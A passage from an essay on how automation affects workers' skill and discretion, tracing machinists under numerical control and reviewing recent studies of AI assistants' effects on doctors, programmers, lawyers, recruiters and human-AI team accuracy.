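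Wage statistics can show that drivers are paid less, but not whether veterans have forgotten the streets or new drivers ever learn them. The simulator tests of airline pilots measured what people could do unaided, but the studies of factories, censuses and job descriptions include no such test.

Averages can also hide the people whose skill has lost its value. For the two kinds of clerk combined, employment grew from about 2.2 million to 2.6 million between 1980 and 2018, and average pay rose from roughly $13.40 an hour to $14.90. Yet more than half of the clerks in 2018 were in the occupation whose pay had fallen. Similarly, by Autor and Thompson's measure, changes in tasks raised the average expertise of jobs by just under a hundredth of a standard deviation per decade across all the occupations they studied, but expertise fell by about as much in farming and mining, and in cleaning and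 protective services.

Even the figures for a single occupation can be misleading. Inventory clerks' pay may have fallen because employers paid the same people less, or because they hired less experienced people as the job became easier. A clerk who started in 1980 would have seen her wages fall in the first case, but might have kept her pay in the second while newcomers earned less. Autor and Thompson found signs of both, but their data were too imprecise for them to tell how much each contributed.

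These numbers show almost nothing about discretion, which mattered to Braverman at least as much as skill. The accounting clerk of 2018 did harder work than her predecessor and earned more for it. Her software may also have stopped her from posting an entry without a supervisor's approval, which wage data and job titles would not show.

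## Whether the machine or the employer's choice reduces skill

If a technology has one fixed effect on skill, an employer who wants to preserve skill can only decide whether to buy it. Advice on design is useful only if the effect depends on how engineers build the machine and how managers divide the work around it. Machine tools, the powered lathes, drills and milling machines that cut metal parts, are the best-documented test of whether it does. Engineers could automate them in more than one way, and factories later organised the work around similar machines quite differently.

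### Two ways to automate a machinist

A machinist in 1945 started from an engineering drawing. He chose the cutting tools and the order of the cuts, clamped the metal in the lathe, and set how fast it turned and how fast the tool moved along it. Then he guided the tool with wheels and levers, stopping to measure the part and slowing down if a change in sound suggested the tool was wearing out. He did both the planning and the cutting, which Braverman accused employers of separating.

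Record-playback, which General Electric and others developed in the late 1940s, left the planning with the machinist. He made the first part by hand while a device recorded the tool's movements on tape, and motors then repeated those movements on each new piece of metal. A factory would need fewer hours of skilled machining but would still need a machinist for each new type of part, and the copies could be no better than his original.

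Numerical control (NC) replaces the recording with calculation. A programmer, usually in an office, turns the drawing into a list of positions and speeds, which early machines read from punched tape. Suppose a steel bar must narrow from 40 mm to 30 mm in diameter over a length of 50 mm. The tool must move 5 mm inwards while it travels 50 mm along the bar, or 0.1 mm in for every millimetre along. Someone who has never used a lathe can calculate this. The operator loads the metal, starts the machine and watches it. In the mid-1970s manufacturers began building microprocessors into the controls, and the technology became known as computer numerical control (CNC). That made it easier to write or correct a program at the machine, so the programmer no longer had to be in an office.

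### Why numerical control won

In *Forces of Production* (1984), the historian David Noble argued that American managers preferred NC partly because it took control of production away from machinists. His essay *Social Choice in Machine Design* links the 1946 strike at General Electric, the largest in the company's history, to the replacement of machinists by less skilled workers. Managers there saw record-playback's reliance on a machinist to make the recording as a defect. Promoters of NC, by contrast, offered it as a "management system". Noble also cites the sociologist Earl Lundgren, who surveyed shops that used NC in the late 1960s and saw planning move from the shop floor to the office. Noble answered the view that NC itself caused this move by pointing out that managers at large metalworking firms had overseen the technology's development, so they may simply have got what they wanted.

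A recording, however, can contain only movements that a machinist can make. *Computerized Machine Tools and the Transformation of US Manufacturing* (Boustan, Choi and Clingingsmith, 2022) explains that engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built the first NC machine under contract to the US Air Force. It cut helicopter rotor components with a precision that skilled operators could not readily match. To cut a smoothly curved surface, a tool may have to move in three directions at once, at rates that keep changing. A programmer can calculate those rates, but nobody can turn three wheels accurately enough to produce them. The Air Force therefore had a good reason to choose NC even if it had no interest in who controlled the shop floor.

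But most metal parts are much simpler than helicopter rotors, and a firm that made shafts and flanges had little use for such precision. It also could not have afforded the early machines. Aircraft companies bought most of them, often under contracts in which the government paid their costs plus a profit. Noble says that the military spent $62 million on development alone. Record-playback had no comparable sponsor. Noble concedes that it had technical shortcomings at first, but he denies that NC beat it in a fair contest.

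Noble's evidence explains why some managers disliked record-playback, but it is less convincing on why NC spread around the world. The cheaper machines that reached ordinary factories came mainly from Japan, where, as Boustan and colleagues describe, toolmakers with government support designed them for small and medium-sized manufacturers. Conflict between American managers and machinists had little to do with that. Military money and the ability to cut difficult shapes probably mattered more than control. Noble also meant his book as a contribution to the labour movement, which is a reason to check his account of managers' motives, though not to dismiss it.

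### Who wrote the programs

After a factory bought a numerically controlled machine, its managers still had to decide who would program it. The US Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, visited firms for *The Effects of Programmable Automation on the Work Environment* (1984) and found that running these machines at those firms was less challenging than conventional machining. But it concluded that the effects of such automation depended on how engineers designed it, how firms applied it and what managers wanted from it.

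Maryellen Kelley, a management researcher, tested this with a national survey. *New Process Technology, Job Design, and Work Organization* (1990) uses answers that production managers in 21 manufacturing industries gave in 1986 and 1987. Plants were sampled randomly within each size group so that small ones were represented as well as large ones. The Los Angeles Times' *Greater Use of Automation in Industry Urged* describes a Harvard study that Kelley co-wrote, which covered more than 1,300 metalworking plants and probably used the same survey. Kelley compared workplaces that let blue-collar workers program the machines with those that did not. She considered the technology and the product market, as well as the plant's career structure, its labour relations and the kind of organisation it belonged to.

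Who programmed the machines depended on more than technology and the market. Even after Kelley allowed for technical and economic conditions, small plants belonging to small firms tended to give machinists the best chance to program. This contradicted a common theory that large firms offer better jobs. Small firms may not have valued skill more than large ones did. A shop with a dozen employees may have no programming office, and an owner with a deadline will let whoever understands the machine write the program.

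Kelley (1989), in *Alternative Forms of Work Organization Under Programmable Automation*, also found that white-collar and blue-collar workers shared control in many plants. For example, a programmer might write the first version of a program, and the machinist might correct it after seeing how the metal behaved. The machinist then keeps some judgment and discretion, even if the official job description assigns all the programming to the office.

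Kelley's results are good evidence that NC did not have one inevitable effect on the machinist's job, but they are weaker evidence about skill itself. Her respondents were managers, who may have overstated how much they trusted their workers, and permission to program does not show that a machinist could still cut a part by hand. Later research on plants has produced conflicting findings. Boustan and colleagues cite Jeffrey Keefe's finding that machine shops replaced machinists with less skilled machine tenders when they adopted the technology. But they also cite Ann Bartel and her co-authors, who found that firms with CNC demanded more skill from newly hired operators. Both findings could be right if employers hired fewer machinists but expected more of each operator.

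Employers did not obviously gain by keeping machinists from programming. Kelley compared plants that used programmable machines and found that the most efficient had more machines per worker and let production workers do more of the programming. Unionised plants were also more efficient than non-union ones. In Britain, *The Impact of NC Machinery upon Manufacturing Industry* (Chiles, 1986) reported that small subcontractors that kept skilled workers on the shop floor survived, while firms that used NC to reduce skill shrank. Well-run firms may be more willing to trust their machinists, and a subcontractor with a new part to make every few days needs flexible people more than a mass producer does. Still, these results count against the view that competition forces every firm to separate programming from cutting. They also make Noble's account of American managers a little more plausible, since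 some managers may have accepted lower efficiency in return for control.

Noble found a contrast in Norway, where the law required employers to collaborate with workers on new technology. Such a law can change who programs a machine without changing the machine itself. That is why Scandinavian unions later tried to influence design directly.

### What happened to jobs and training

Even if managers can choose, most of them might choose alike. Boustan and colleagues estimated the overall result for American metalworking from about 1970 to 2007. They took the mix of tools that each industry used in 1958 and tracked how quickly Japanese, German and Italian exports of each kind of tool switched to computer control (CNC). They did this because comparing factories that bought CNC machines with factories that did not could mislead, as the buyers may already have been growing faster. Aircraft factories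 relied heavily on boring and milling machines, which switched early, while car factories used more gear-cutting machines, which switched late. By this measure, CNC's share of the tools in use in 1990 was about ten percentage points higher in aircraft than in motor vehicles.

A difference of that size was associated with about 9% more output per worker and 11% fewer production jobs. Employment of people with no education beyond high school fell by 14% to 21%, while employment of college graduates rose by nearly 19%. The increase for graduates disappears if the analysis excludes makers of precision mechanisms, the most exposed industry, but the relative shift towards educated workers remains. Displaced workers seem to have found other jobs, because areas with more CNC lost jobs in metal manufacturing but gained about as many in other industries, largely other kinds of manufacturing.

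These figures cover all the factories in an industry, whatever their managers decided about programming, so they do not contradict Kelley. A small shop could make its machinists more skilled while the industry as a whole hired fewer people like them. The drop in hiring does limit what an employer's good intentions can achieve, because learning to program helps a machinist only if he still has a job.

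Unions seem to have affected who kept their jobs. For the same ten-point difference, non-union employment fell by about 15%, while union employment showed no clear change. Boustan and colleagues suspect that unionised firms agreed to protect jobs, but they cannot rule out that these firms bought the machines more slowly. When General Motors planned to re-equip its plant in Linden, New Jersey, in 1984, the union negotiated buyouts and job guarantees and did not oppose the new machines. But a job guarantee does not necessarily preserve skill, because a machinist could stay on the payroll and spend his days loading metal for a program someone else had written.

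Some workers responded by going back to school. Among men in metal manufacturing without a bachelor's degree, a ten-point increase in exposure to CNC raised college enrolment by 2.5 percentage points, compared with a usual enrolment rate of about 5%. Most of the increase was in full-time study for four-year degrees. Colleges meanwhile expanded courses in subjects such as machine-tool technology and manufacturing engineering. The retraining increased workers' skills, but they did much of it on their own time. A man of fifty with a family would have found a four-year degree much harder than a few weeks of instruction at his own machine.

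### A lathe built for machinists

A few engineers tried to build machines that would keep skilled work on the shop floor. Howard Rosenbrock, a control engineer, complained that his profession routinely designed jobs that wasted most of a person's abilities, though it would hate to waste most of an expensive machine's. In the 1980s he led a publicly funded project at the University of Manchester Institute of Science and Technology to develop a manufacturing system "in which operators are not subordinate to machines". The project centred on a CNC lathe, and social scientists worked with the engineers on the design from early on.

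The lathe differed from an ordinary CNC lathe mainly in its software. The machinist programmed it at the machine by describing the shape of the part, choosing the tools and the order of the cuts, and checking the result on a screen before cutting metal. The computer did the geometry. Unlike record-playback, this method did not limit the lathe to shapes that a person could cut by hand. The machinist still made the decisions that required knowledge of metal, and he could learn from the results. Related work by Paul Kidd, one of the project's engineers, produced a system to advise skilled machinists on cutting conditions and leave the decision to them.

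Mike Cooley had reached similar ideas as a design engineer and union activist at Lucas Aerospace. Shop stewards there, facing job losses, published a plan in 1976 for products the company could make instead of weapons. The company rejected the plan and later dismissed him. In his book *Architect or Bee?* Cooley argued that computers were doing to engineers and designers what earlier machines had done to craftsmen, and that engineers should build tools that extend a skilled person's knowledge. He later worked for the Greater London Enterprise Board, which helped set up a European project on human-centred manufacturing with British, Danish and German partners. The project extended Rosenbrock's approach from a single lathe to the design and planning of production.

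The Manchester team showed that such a lathe could be built, but it remained a research machine. No well-known trial compared it with an office-programmed lathe on the same parts over months of production, so its effect on output is unknown. Kelley's results suggest that machinists who program can be efficient, but the plants she studied used commercial equipment.

The lathe could have worked well and still failed to spread. Universities do not sell machine tools, and British manufacturers were poorly placed to compete in the world market. By 1981, Japan already supplied more than 60% of the world market for CNC lathes, according to Boustan and colleagues. Japanese and other makers had also begun selling controls that a machinist could program from menus at the machine. A buyer who wanted shop-floor programming could get much of it from them, with a service contract and spare parts, and had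 little reason to wait for a prototype. Other firms were connecting their machines directly to computer-aided design systems, which left less programming to do on the shop floor.

The project still shows that engineers can design for skill without giving up numerical control. But a manager who bought the Manchester lathe could have told the machinist to run only programs from the office. Record-playback would have been harder to use that way, because a skilled worker had to make a part before it could produce anything. A design can make a way of organising work easier or harder, and some designs leave the employer much more freedom than others.

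### The cleaner's app and the driver's app

AI assistants probably leave employers more freedom than machine tools did. Acemoglu and colleagues compare two apps, Empowerment Companion for cleaners and Amazon Flex for delivery drivers. Both can give workers instructions through a phone and collect information about how the job went. The Companion uses these functions to help cleaners do more without a supervisor, while Flex uses them to do much of the supervisor's job.

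A small technical change could turn the Companion's camera into a means of surveillance. This would happen if the results of its stain checks also went to a manager, who ranked cleaners by them and dismissed those at the bottom. A cleaner might still learn which product removes wine from a carpet, but she would have much less freedom to ignore a bad suggestion, because a failed experiment would count against her.

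The cleaning and delivery cases are weaker evidence than the machine-tool case. The similarity between their technologies is only a guess, the jobs differ, and a social enterprise has reasons to support its workers that a delivery company may lack. A proper test would follow Kelley by surveying many employers that use the same assistant and asking who may override it and who sees the records.

An employer can change who receives an app's data, or make its suggestions compulsory, with an overnight update. Machinists faced this risk less often, because moving programming from the shop floor to an office meant hiring programmers and reorganising the factory, which gave workers warning. To prevent such updates, a developer could keep the camera's results on the cleaner's own phone, so that a manager who wanted to rank cleaners would need a different product.

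## What AI assistants do to workers' skill and discretion

Several researchers have now tested what people can do without an AI assistant after working with one. Wage records could not show this for inventory clerks who used computers. The results conflict, with some people doing worse on their own after using AI and others doing better. Most of the experiments lasted between ten minutes and three months, which is a short time to lose or master a skill.

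### Do experts lose skill?

The most cited evidence of skill loss comes from 19 Polish endoscopists whose centres had introduced an AI detector for colonoscopies. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies the doctors did without the detector before it arrived with those they did without it in the three months after. The share of patients in whom the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. HMP Global Learning Network gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for the fall, so the data fit anything from a slight decline to a severe one.

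Margondai and colleagues summarise other specialists' published objections. The patients examined before and after exposure to AI were different people, who differed in ways that affect how many growths there are to find. Patients of 60 or over, for example, had 3.6 times the odds of a detected adenoma. But Budzyń and colleagues allowed for age and sex, and the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower after exposure to AI. The raw rates imply a 27% fall in the odds, so differences in age and sex explain none of it. Other differences might, such as the reasons for the examinations. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, similarly warned in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that factors other than AI might have influenced the findings.

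Budzyń and colleagues also did not report withdrawal times, which is how long each doctor spent looking at the bowel while drawing the instrument out. A doctor who hurries will miss growths that she is able to recognise. If hurrying rather than lost skill explained the missed growths, patients would be no better off, but the hospital would need to slow its doctors down rather than retrain them.

The critics' other main point is that two related measures, the number of adenomas per colonoscopy and the detection of advanced growths, did not fall significantly. Margondai and colleagues find this hard to square with a real loss of skill. I̶t̶

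That objection is weaker than it seems, because advanced growths are rarer and a study of 19 doctors could easily miss a real decline in finding them. However, a long-term study of computer-aided detection, published in *Endoscopy* in 2025, reported no sign of deskilling. The Polish result gives a hospital good reason to check how its own doctors perform with the detector off, but it is weak evidence that AI erodes experts' skill in general.

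Cancer specialists have described a similar loss over a longer period. In *From Future of Work to Future of Workers*, Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues (2026) followed a commercial system that drafts radiation treatment plans for staff to review and adjust. The study covered the system's first 12 months at a five-site North American hospital group. Its 42 participants were doctors, medical physicists, administrators and dosimetrists (who work out how to hit a tumour while sparing healthy tissue). By the hospital's own measures, planning became 15% faster and the plans slightly better.

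The staff were less sure. One dosimetrist, who used to make three or four candidate plans by hand, now often stopped at one or two after seeing the AI's. A senior oncologist said, "My intuition is rusting." By the ninth month, at least three of the seven dosimetrists said they had become slower and less proficient at planning by hand. Reliance also varied with the case. Even sceptics accepted the AI's plan for a simple tumour, while another senior oncologist ignored it for a patient with unusual anatomy. Less experienced staff sometimes felt safe relying on it for difficult cases too.

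This is detailed evidence of how skilled people feel they are after a year with an AI tool, but much weaker evidence of what they can do. Ehsan and colleagues tested unaided planning only once, when they asked a couple of dosimetrists to make a plan from scratch during a workshop. The dosimetrists took longer than they used to, but the exercise was informal and had no comparison group. Partway through the study, the researchers also added a display to the tool, at the staff's request, showing who had made earlier decisions and why. Still, the hospital's figures could not have confirmed or refuted the dosimetrists' view of their own skills, because the hospital measured only their work with the AI on.

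### Do beginners fail to learn?

Measuring never-skilling requires a comparison group that learns without the tool. A January 2026 trial by Shen and Tamkin included one. It was published by Anthropic, which sells a coding assistant. They recruited 52 software developers, most of them junior, who used Python regularly but did not know Trio, a Python library for programs that handle several operations at once. The developers had 35 minutes to build two features with Trio. Some had an AI assistant that could write the correct code on request, and the others worked without one. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

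The developers who used AI scored 50% on average, compared with 67% for those who coded by hand. The gap was widest on questions about debugging, or finding out why code fails. The hand coders ran into more errors and had to fix them alone, and Shen and Tamkin think this is how they learned. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance.

Shen and Tamkin also watched screen recordings of the AI group and found six ways of using the assistant.

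| How the developer used the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Had it do the whole task | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began with a question or two, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
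| Relied on it to find and fix errors | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

The seven people who asked only about concepts did about as well on the quiz as the hand coders and finished roughly three minutes sooner, so using AI did not have to reduce their learning. But the developers chose their own approach, and someone who already understood programming well might both ask about concepts and do well on a quiz. In groups this small, one such person can change the average a lot. The comparison between 50% and 67% is more trustworthy because Shen and Tamkin assigned people to those groups at random. Still, the quiz measured only what developers remembered a few minutes later, not whether the AI users would have caught up after a month with Trio.

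*When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) describes an experiment in which Bastani and colleagues (2025) tested two kinds of AI on high-school mathematics students. Students with an ordinary ChatGPT interface got practice grades 48% higher than students without AI, but their exam grades were 17% lower once the AI was gone. Students with an AI tutor that gave hints also got higher practice grades, and they did not suffer the same loss in the exam. A teacher who saw only the practice grades would have thought the ordinary chatbot a success. These were schoolchildren, but a firm that judges its trainees by their AI-assisted work has the same problem.

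Some of the harm may come from people giving up sooner. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three online experiments with 1,222 people. In one, Americans solved 12 fraction problems, some with GPT-5 in a sidebar that already held the answers. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three more problems. The people who had used the AI solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while the others solved 74% and skipped 11%. Guessing carried no penalty, so skipping a problem suggests they did not want to try.

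Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a flaw in the experiment may have inflated that 17-point gap. They removed people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, to exclude anyone who could not do fractions at all, but such people in the AI group could copy the answers and stay in. In total, exclusions removed 26% of the comparison group and only 3% of the AI group. The second experiment screened people with a short test before anyone could use the AI, and the gap shrank to six points, 71% against 77%. The difference in skipping became too small to distinguish from chance. A third experiment, on reading comprehension, again found that people did worse alone after using AI.

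In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. Those who asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people with no AI. This looks similar to the result with the mathematics tutor, but the gap may partly reflect differences between the people who asked for hints and those who asked for answers. People who had the AI and said they never used it solved 89%, far more than people with no AI, although the two groups had worked in nearly the same way. That difference presumably reflects the kind of person who ignores an AI.

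People don't forget fractions in fifteen minutes, so the experiments more likely measured missed practice and lower effort than lost skill, and the participants had no stake in improving. A trainee accountant whose career depends on the work might try harder, or less hard under a deadline. INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning* suggests that good intentions are not enough. It describes chess training in which some learners could ask an AI tutor for help at any time, and warns that such help can erode practice even when learners know it is bad for them.

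The clearest workplace precedent is robotic surgery, which did not involve AI. Yao cites Matthew Beane's research on robots that put the expert surgeon in control at a console. Surgeons then needed less help from trainees, so the trainees lost practice without anyone having to choose the easy option. The approved ways of learning surgery stopped working, and some trainees found other ways to practise. A senior lawyer who gives her first drafts to an AI could likewise deprive junior lawyers of practice, even if they never use the software.

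### Who gains lasting skill?

The best evidence of gains in an ordinary job comes from customer support. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied about 5,000 agents at a large software company that introduced an AI assistant. According to Brookings, productivity rose by 34% among novices and less skilled agents but hardly changed among the most experienced. Yao reports that when the assistant went down, agents who had been using it still handled chats faster than they had before they got it.

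Outages make a good test because the agents could not choose when to work without the AI. But new agents get faster with experience anyway, so any estimate of how much the AI taught them depends on how well the comparison accounts for that. Speed is also only part of the job, and an agent might have learned phrases that close a chat quickly without getting better at diagnosing an unusual fault.

Patent lawyers are a harder test because their mistakes can be costly and difficult to see. David Autor, who helped make the case for pro-worker AI, and six Google researchers followed 133 patent lawyers at 11 American firms for three months. Nordqvist (2026), in *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience*, reports that lawyers with a specialised AI tool wrote drafts that scored 0.34 standard deviations higher after 10 days and 0.38 higher after 90. Independent lawyers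 scored the drafts without knowing who had used the tool. If scores are normally distributed, a gain of 0.38 standard deviations would move an average lawyer ahead of about 65% of colleagues.

The researchers then had both groups review a patent application without AI. Lawyers who had used the tool for three months outperformed the comparison group by 0.32 standard deviations, according to The Signal's *Human Advancement* (2026). The benefit went to those with at least seven years' experience, who were ahead by 0.45 standard deviations. Junior lawyers had improved most while using the AI but showed no average gain without it, because more of them did well and more did badly than in the comparison group. Autor warned young professionals about "the illusion of competence" in an interview with Fortune (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The economist behind the 'China shock' says AI is a paradoxical 'skill-disequalizer'*).

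The result for junior lawyers is fragile. *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과* (2026), a summary on a Korean programmers' forum, reports that only 24 juniors took the unaided test, seven of them in the comparison group. One unusually good or bad lawyer among those seven could change the result. Only 91 of the 133 lawyers completed the study, and those who stayed may have been unusually keen. Google paid for the research, and the firms already did patent work for Google. The seniors' gain remains plausible, but a firm should not plan its training around the juniors' result until someone replicates it with more juniors.

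In a shorter experiment, *Learning not cheating* (Lira, Rogers and colleagues, 2025), people practised writing cover letters with or without AI. Those with AI improved more, although they spent less time and typed less. But people who only saw an AI-written letter, and could not edit it, did just as well. They seem to have learned from a good example, which an employer could provide without giving anyone an assistant.

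In another trial, law students who used AI to make sense of unfamiliar legal sources later did better than other students at applying the rules without AI, as Daniel Schwarcz explains in the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* The other students also used AI, but only to edit their work at the end, according to Midwest Frontier AI. The trial is therefore better evidence about when to use AI than about whether to use it. Minnesota Law Magazine's *AI and the Future of Human Legal Reasoning* (2026) adds that the tasks were more structured than much real legal work, and that the effects of relying on AI for years are still unknown.

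### Why the results differ

Most of the people who lost skill, or failed to gain it, had let the AI do what researchers later tested them on. The doctors had used the detector to look for growths before they had to do so without it, and the sidebar had given people answers to fraction problems before they had to solve some themselves. Yao calls this using AI as a substitute for practice rather than a complement to it. By contrast, developers who asked about concepts still had to write the program themselves, and the students with the hint-giving tutor still had to finish the problem.

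Effort cannot be the whole explanation, because the cover-letter writers learned more while doing less. A reader can see most of what makes a finished letter good, such as its tone and what it leaves out. Support agents may learn from suggested replies in the same way. But a student who sees the answer to a fraction problem learns almost nothing about how to solve the next one. Experienced endoscopists already know what an adenoma looks like, so more examples would teach them little, but a detector might weaken their habit of searching the bowel carefully.

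Autor and his co-authors tested unaided reviewing, not unaided drafting. Lawyers with an AI that writes drafts presumably spend more of their day reviewing, so the seniors may have improved at a task the tool made them practise while getting worse at drafting from a blank page. The trial is encouraging for someone who only wants lawyers to be able to check AI's work, but it didn't measure the effect on drafting, which is the main question for someone who values that craft.

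Experience probably affects what a worker learns from the same AI tool. A senior patent lawyer can see why a claim is too broad and may remember the point, while a junior may accept the wording because it sounds right. But novices made lasting gains in speed in customer support, where workers need to understand less before an example is useful. The difficulty of the job may therefore matter as much as the worker's experience.

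Yao has looked for these differences over a much longer period, among 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. Because he could not see who used AI, he looked for traces it would probably leave, such as solving more problems on the first attempt and making fewer quick corrections. After ChatGPT's release, users whose traces were one standard deviation stronger gained about 18 fewer rating points, a shortfall equal to 6% of the average gain. People who had also entered elite contests that ban AI showed no clear loss. Among recent entrants who reached the finals of one such contest, those whose traces had strengthened more were on teams that scored higher.

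Yao thinks the qualifying rounds admit people who use AI to practise and exclude those who use it instead of practising. That fits the experiments, but solving more problems on the first try is an uncertain sign of AI use. Programmers also do this as they improve, and the shift in practice did not line up closely with the release of either ChatGPT or GitHub Copilot, an earlier coding assistant. Yao also cites an older example from chess, where training with computers raised players' ratings by roughly 11 points a year. A chess computer replaces the opponent, so players still have to find their own moves, and tournaments forbid computer help.

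Research on calculators is another reason not to assume that AI assistants erode skill. Margondai and colleagues cite two reviews, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, in which students who used calculators became better at both calculation and problem-solving. Students with calculators still have to decide what to calculate, but generative AI can make that decision too. Margondai and colleagues therefore think it might not bring the same gains, though they call this a hypothesis with limited support.

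Of the studies described here, only the one by Ehsan and colleagues followed employees using a particular AI assistant for a year or more, and it barely tested what they could do without it. Yao has years of data, but on competitors whose AI use he had to infer. The endoscopists and the patent lawyers worked with AI for about three months. A trial of that length can detect the loss of a skill that fades quickly, as some flying skills do, but it cannot show whether a junior lawyer who starts with AI today will be able to run a difficult case in 2034, by which time the tools will have changed several times. A developer in late 2026 who hands an agent a day's work also works more like the four people in Shen and Tamkin's trial who delegated everything than like the seven who asked about concepts.

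### What happens to discretion?

Researchers can test a skill quickly, but to assess discretion they have to look at both what an employer allows and what workers actually do with their authority. The two can differ widely, as interviews with 22 American recruiters in *Resume-ing Control* show. Almost all felt in charge of their hiring decisions. One said, "I'm the deciding factor, right?" Another said his team used no AI for real decisions, but he also said that AI turned a conversation with the hiring manager into the interview questions and the scoring guide, and that his team did not have to do much beyond that.

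When a recruiter who uses AI makes the final choice, the software has already influenced what counts as a good candidate and what the recruiter knows about each one. One recruiter said she could "almost blindly" move forward the 15% of applicants whom an AI agent had approved. She still felt in control because she was responsible for the result. Another passed AI summaries of interviews to hiring managers and said that people rarely went back to the transcripts. One team didn't notice that AI had added an unsuitable item to a scoring guide, and the item distorted the ranking of candidates.

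Yao cites an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which recruiters with a high-quality AI tool disengaged, deferred to it and stopped improving. Unlike Melissa Beebe, the nurse with the sepsis alert, these recruiters could have overridden almost anything, but they often did not look closely enough to find a reason. So a better tool may leave workers with less say in practice, even if their employer never changes a rule.

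Employers had a more visible role in the decision to adopt AI at all. One recruiter's company had set every department a goal of using AI more productively, and another recruiter said her company was asking staff to use it. Applicants added to the pressure by using AI to send more applications than recruiters could read. Some recruiters responded by trusting their own sense of whether a candidate would fit the company's culture, because they could no longer learn much from polished CVs. They kept their discretion, but relying on gut feeling also makes it easy for bias to influence their decisions.

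Skill and discretion seemed to weaken together among the juniors. One recruiter who had an AI write her screening questions said she was "just reading from a prompter", and knew she would learn more from proper training. The recruiter who spoke of being unable to do her job without ChatGPT was describing a future she wanted to avoid, and she was trying to rely on it less. A worker who depends on AI that much can have full authority to reject its suggestion but be unable to come up with an alternative.

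Twenty-two interviews cannot show how common any of this is. The researchers sought out people who used generative AI for hiring, and most of those they contacted did not take part. Recruiters who dislike the technology, or whose employers forbid them to discuss it, are probably missing. But the hospital study found something similar in a different profession. One physicist told Ehsan and colleagues, "I always check the AI, and sometimes doubt myself even when I disagree." Margondai and colleagues also cite a survey of 319 office and professional workers in which people with more confidence in AI reported thinking less critically when they used it. They may have been right to think less critically about tasks that AI does well, and a survey cannot separate those cases from the others.

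None of this research measures who sets the pace of work. The Danish survey by Holm and Lorenz came closer, linking some uses of AI to a tighter pace, but it predates ChatGPT. Employers could learn more from their own records, since software can log how long a worker spends on each case and how often she rejects its advice. They would have to interpret the logs carefully, because if a nurse overrides 1% of alerts, the system may be excellent, she may have stopped reading the alerts, or her manager may penalise her for every override.

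## Whether human judgment still improves the result

Whether it matters that a nurse rarely overrides an alert depends partly on whether her overrides help her patients. An employer who cares only about results has a reason to preserve her judgment if she and the software together do better than the software alone. Many experiments have compared people who use AI with people who don't, but far fewer have also measured how the AI performs alone.

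### People, AI and the two together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

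In one experiment, people and AI judged whether hotel reviews were fake. People were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people who saw the AI's answers 69%, so the AI was more accurate alone. The same researchers had people identify birds in photographs. People scored 81% and the AI 73%, but together they reached 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI. Across all the experiments, people working with AI scored 0.46 standard deviations higher than people alone when people were the better partner, and 0.54 lower than the AI alone when the AI was better.

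The kind of task also mattered. Pairs lost 0.27 when they chose between fixed options, such as diagnoses, and gained 0.19 when they created something, such as a text or an image, though that gain could be due to chance. Vaccaro and colleagues think creative work divides more naturally because a person can supply the idea and leave the routine details to the AI. In most of the decision experiments, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then picked an answer. Only three experiments assigned them separate parts of the job in advance.

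Most of that research used older AI that could not generate text or images. In October 2026 the same team published a successor, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), that covers only generative AI. They had AI agents find and combine the results of 420 papers. People with AI again beat people alone, by 0.53. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.35. Pairs did better where they divided the work, though those experiments may have differed in other ways. The team checked only 30 papers at each stage of the agents' work. Results also varied so much that the average is a poor guide to any one workplace.

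*Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* argues that medicine should compare doctors who have AI with doctors who don't, because regulators require human oversight anyway. That is the right comparison for a hospital deciding what to buy this year, but lawmakers cannot use it to determine whether requiring a doctor improves the diagnosis.

### Results with newer models

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (*From Tool to Teammate*, 2025) gave 70 American doctors difficult cases and a version of GPT-4 that compared its own assessment with theirs. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, 2026) had 46 doctors answer dermatology questions, look at an AI's answers and sources, and then answer again. Li, Ma and colleagues (*Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, 2026) ran a similar test with 42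 orthopaedic doctors.

Outside medicine, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested online workers on questions ranging from science to spotting deception. The last row of the table covers the questions on which the study's AI, GPT-5-mini, was least confident, where human help should be most useful.

| Study | People alone | People with AI | AI alone |
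|---|---|---|---|
| Everett and colleagues | 75% | 82–85% | 87% |
| Chanda and colleagues | 70.8% | 82.6% | 87.5% |
| Li and colleagues, senior doctors | 58.7% | 83.3% | 90% |
| Xu and colleagues, hardest questions for the AI | 28.4% | 38.3% | 37.7% |

(The 87.5% follows from Chanda and colleagues' counts, in which the AI was right for 644 of the doctors' 736 decisions.)

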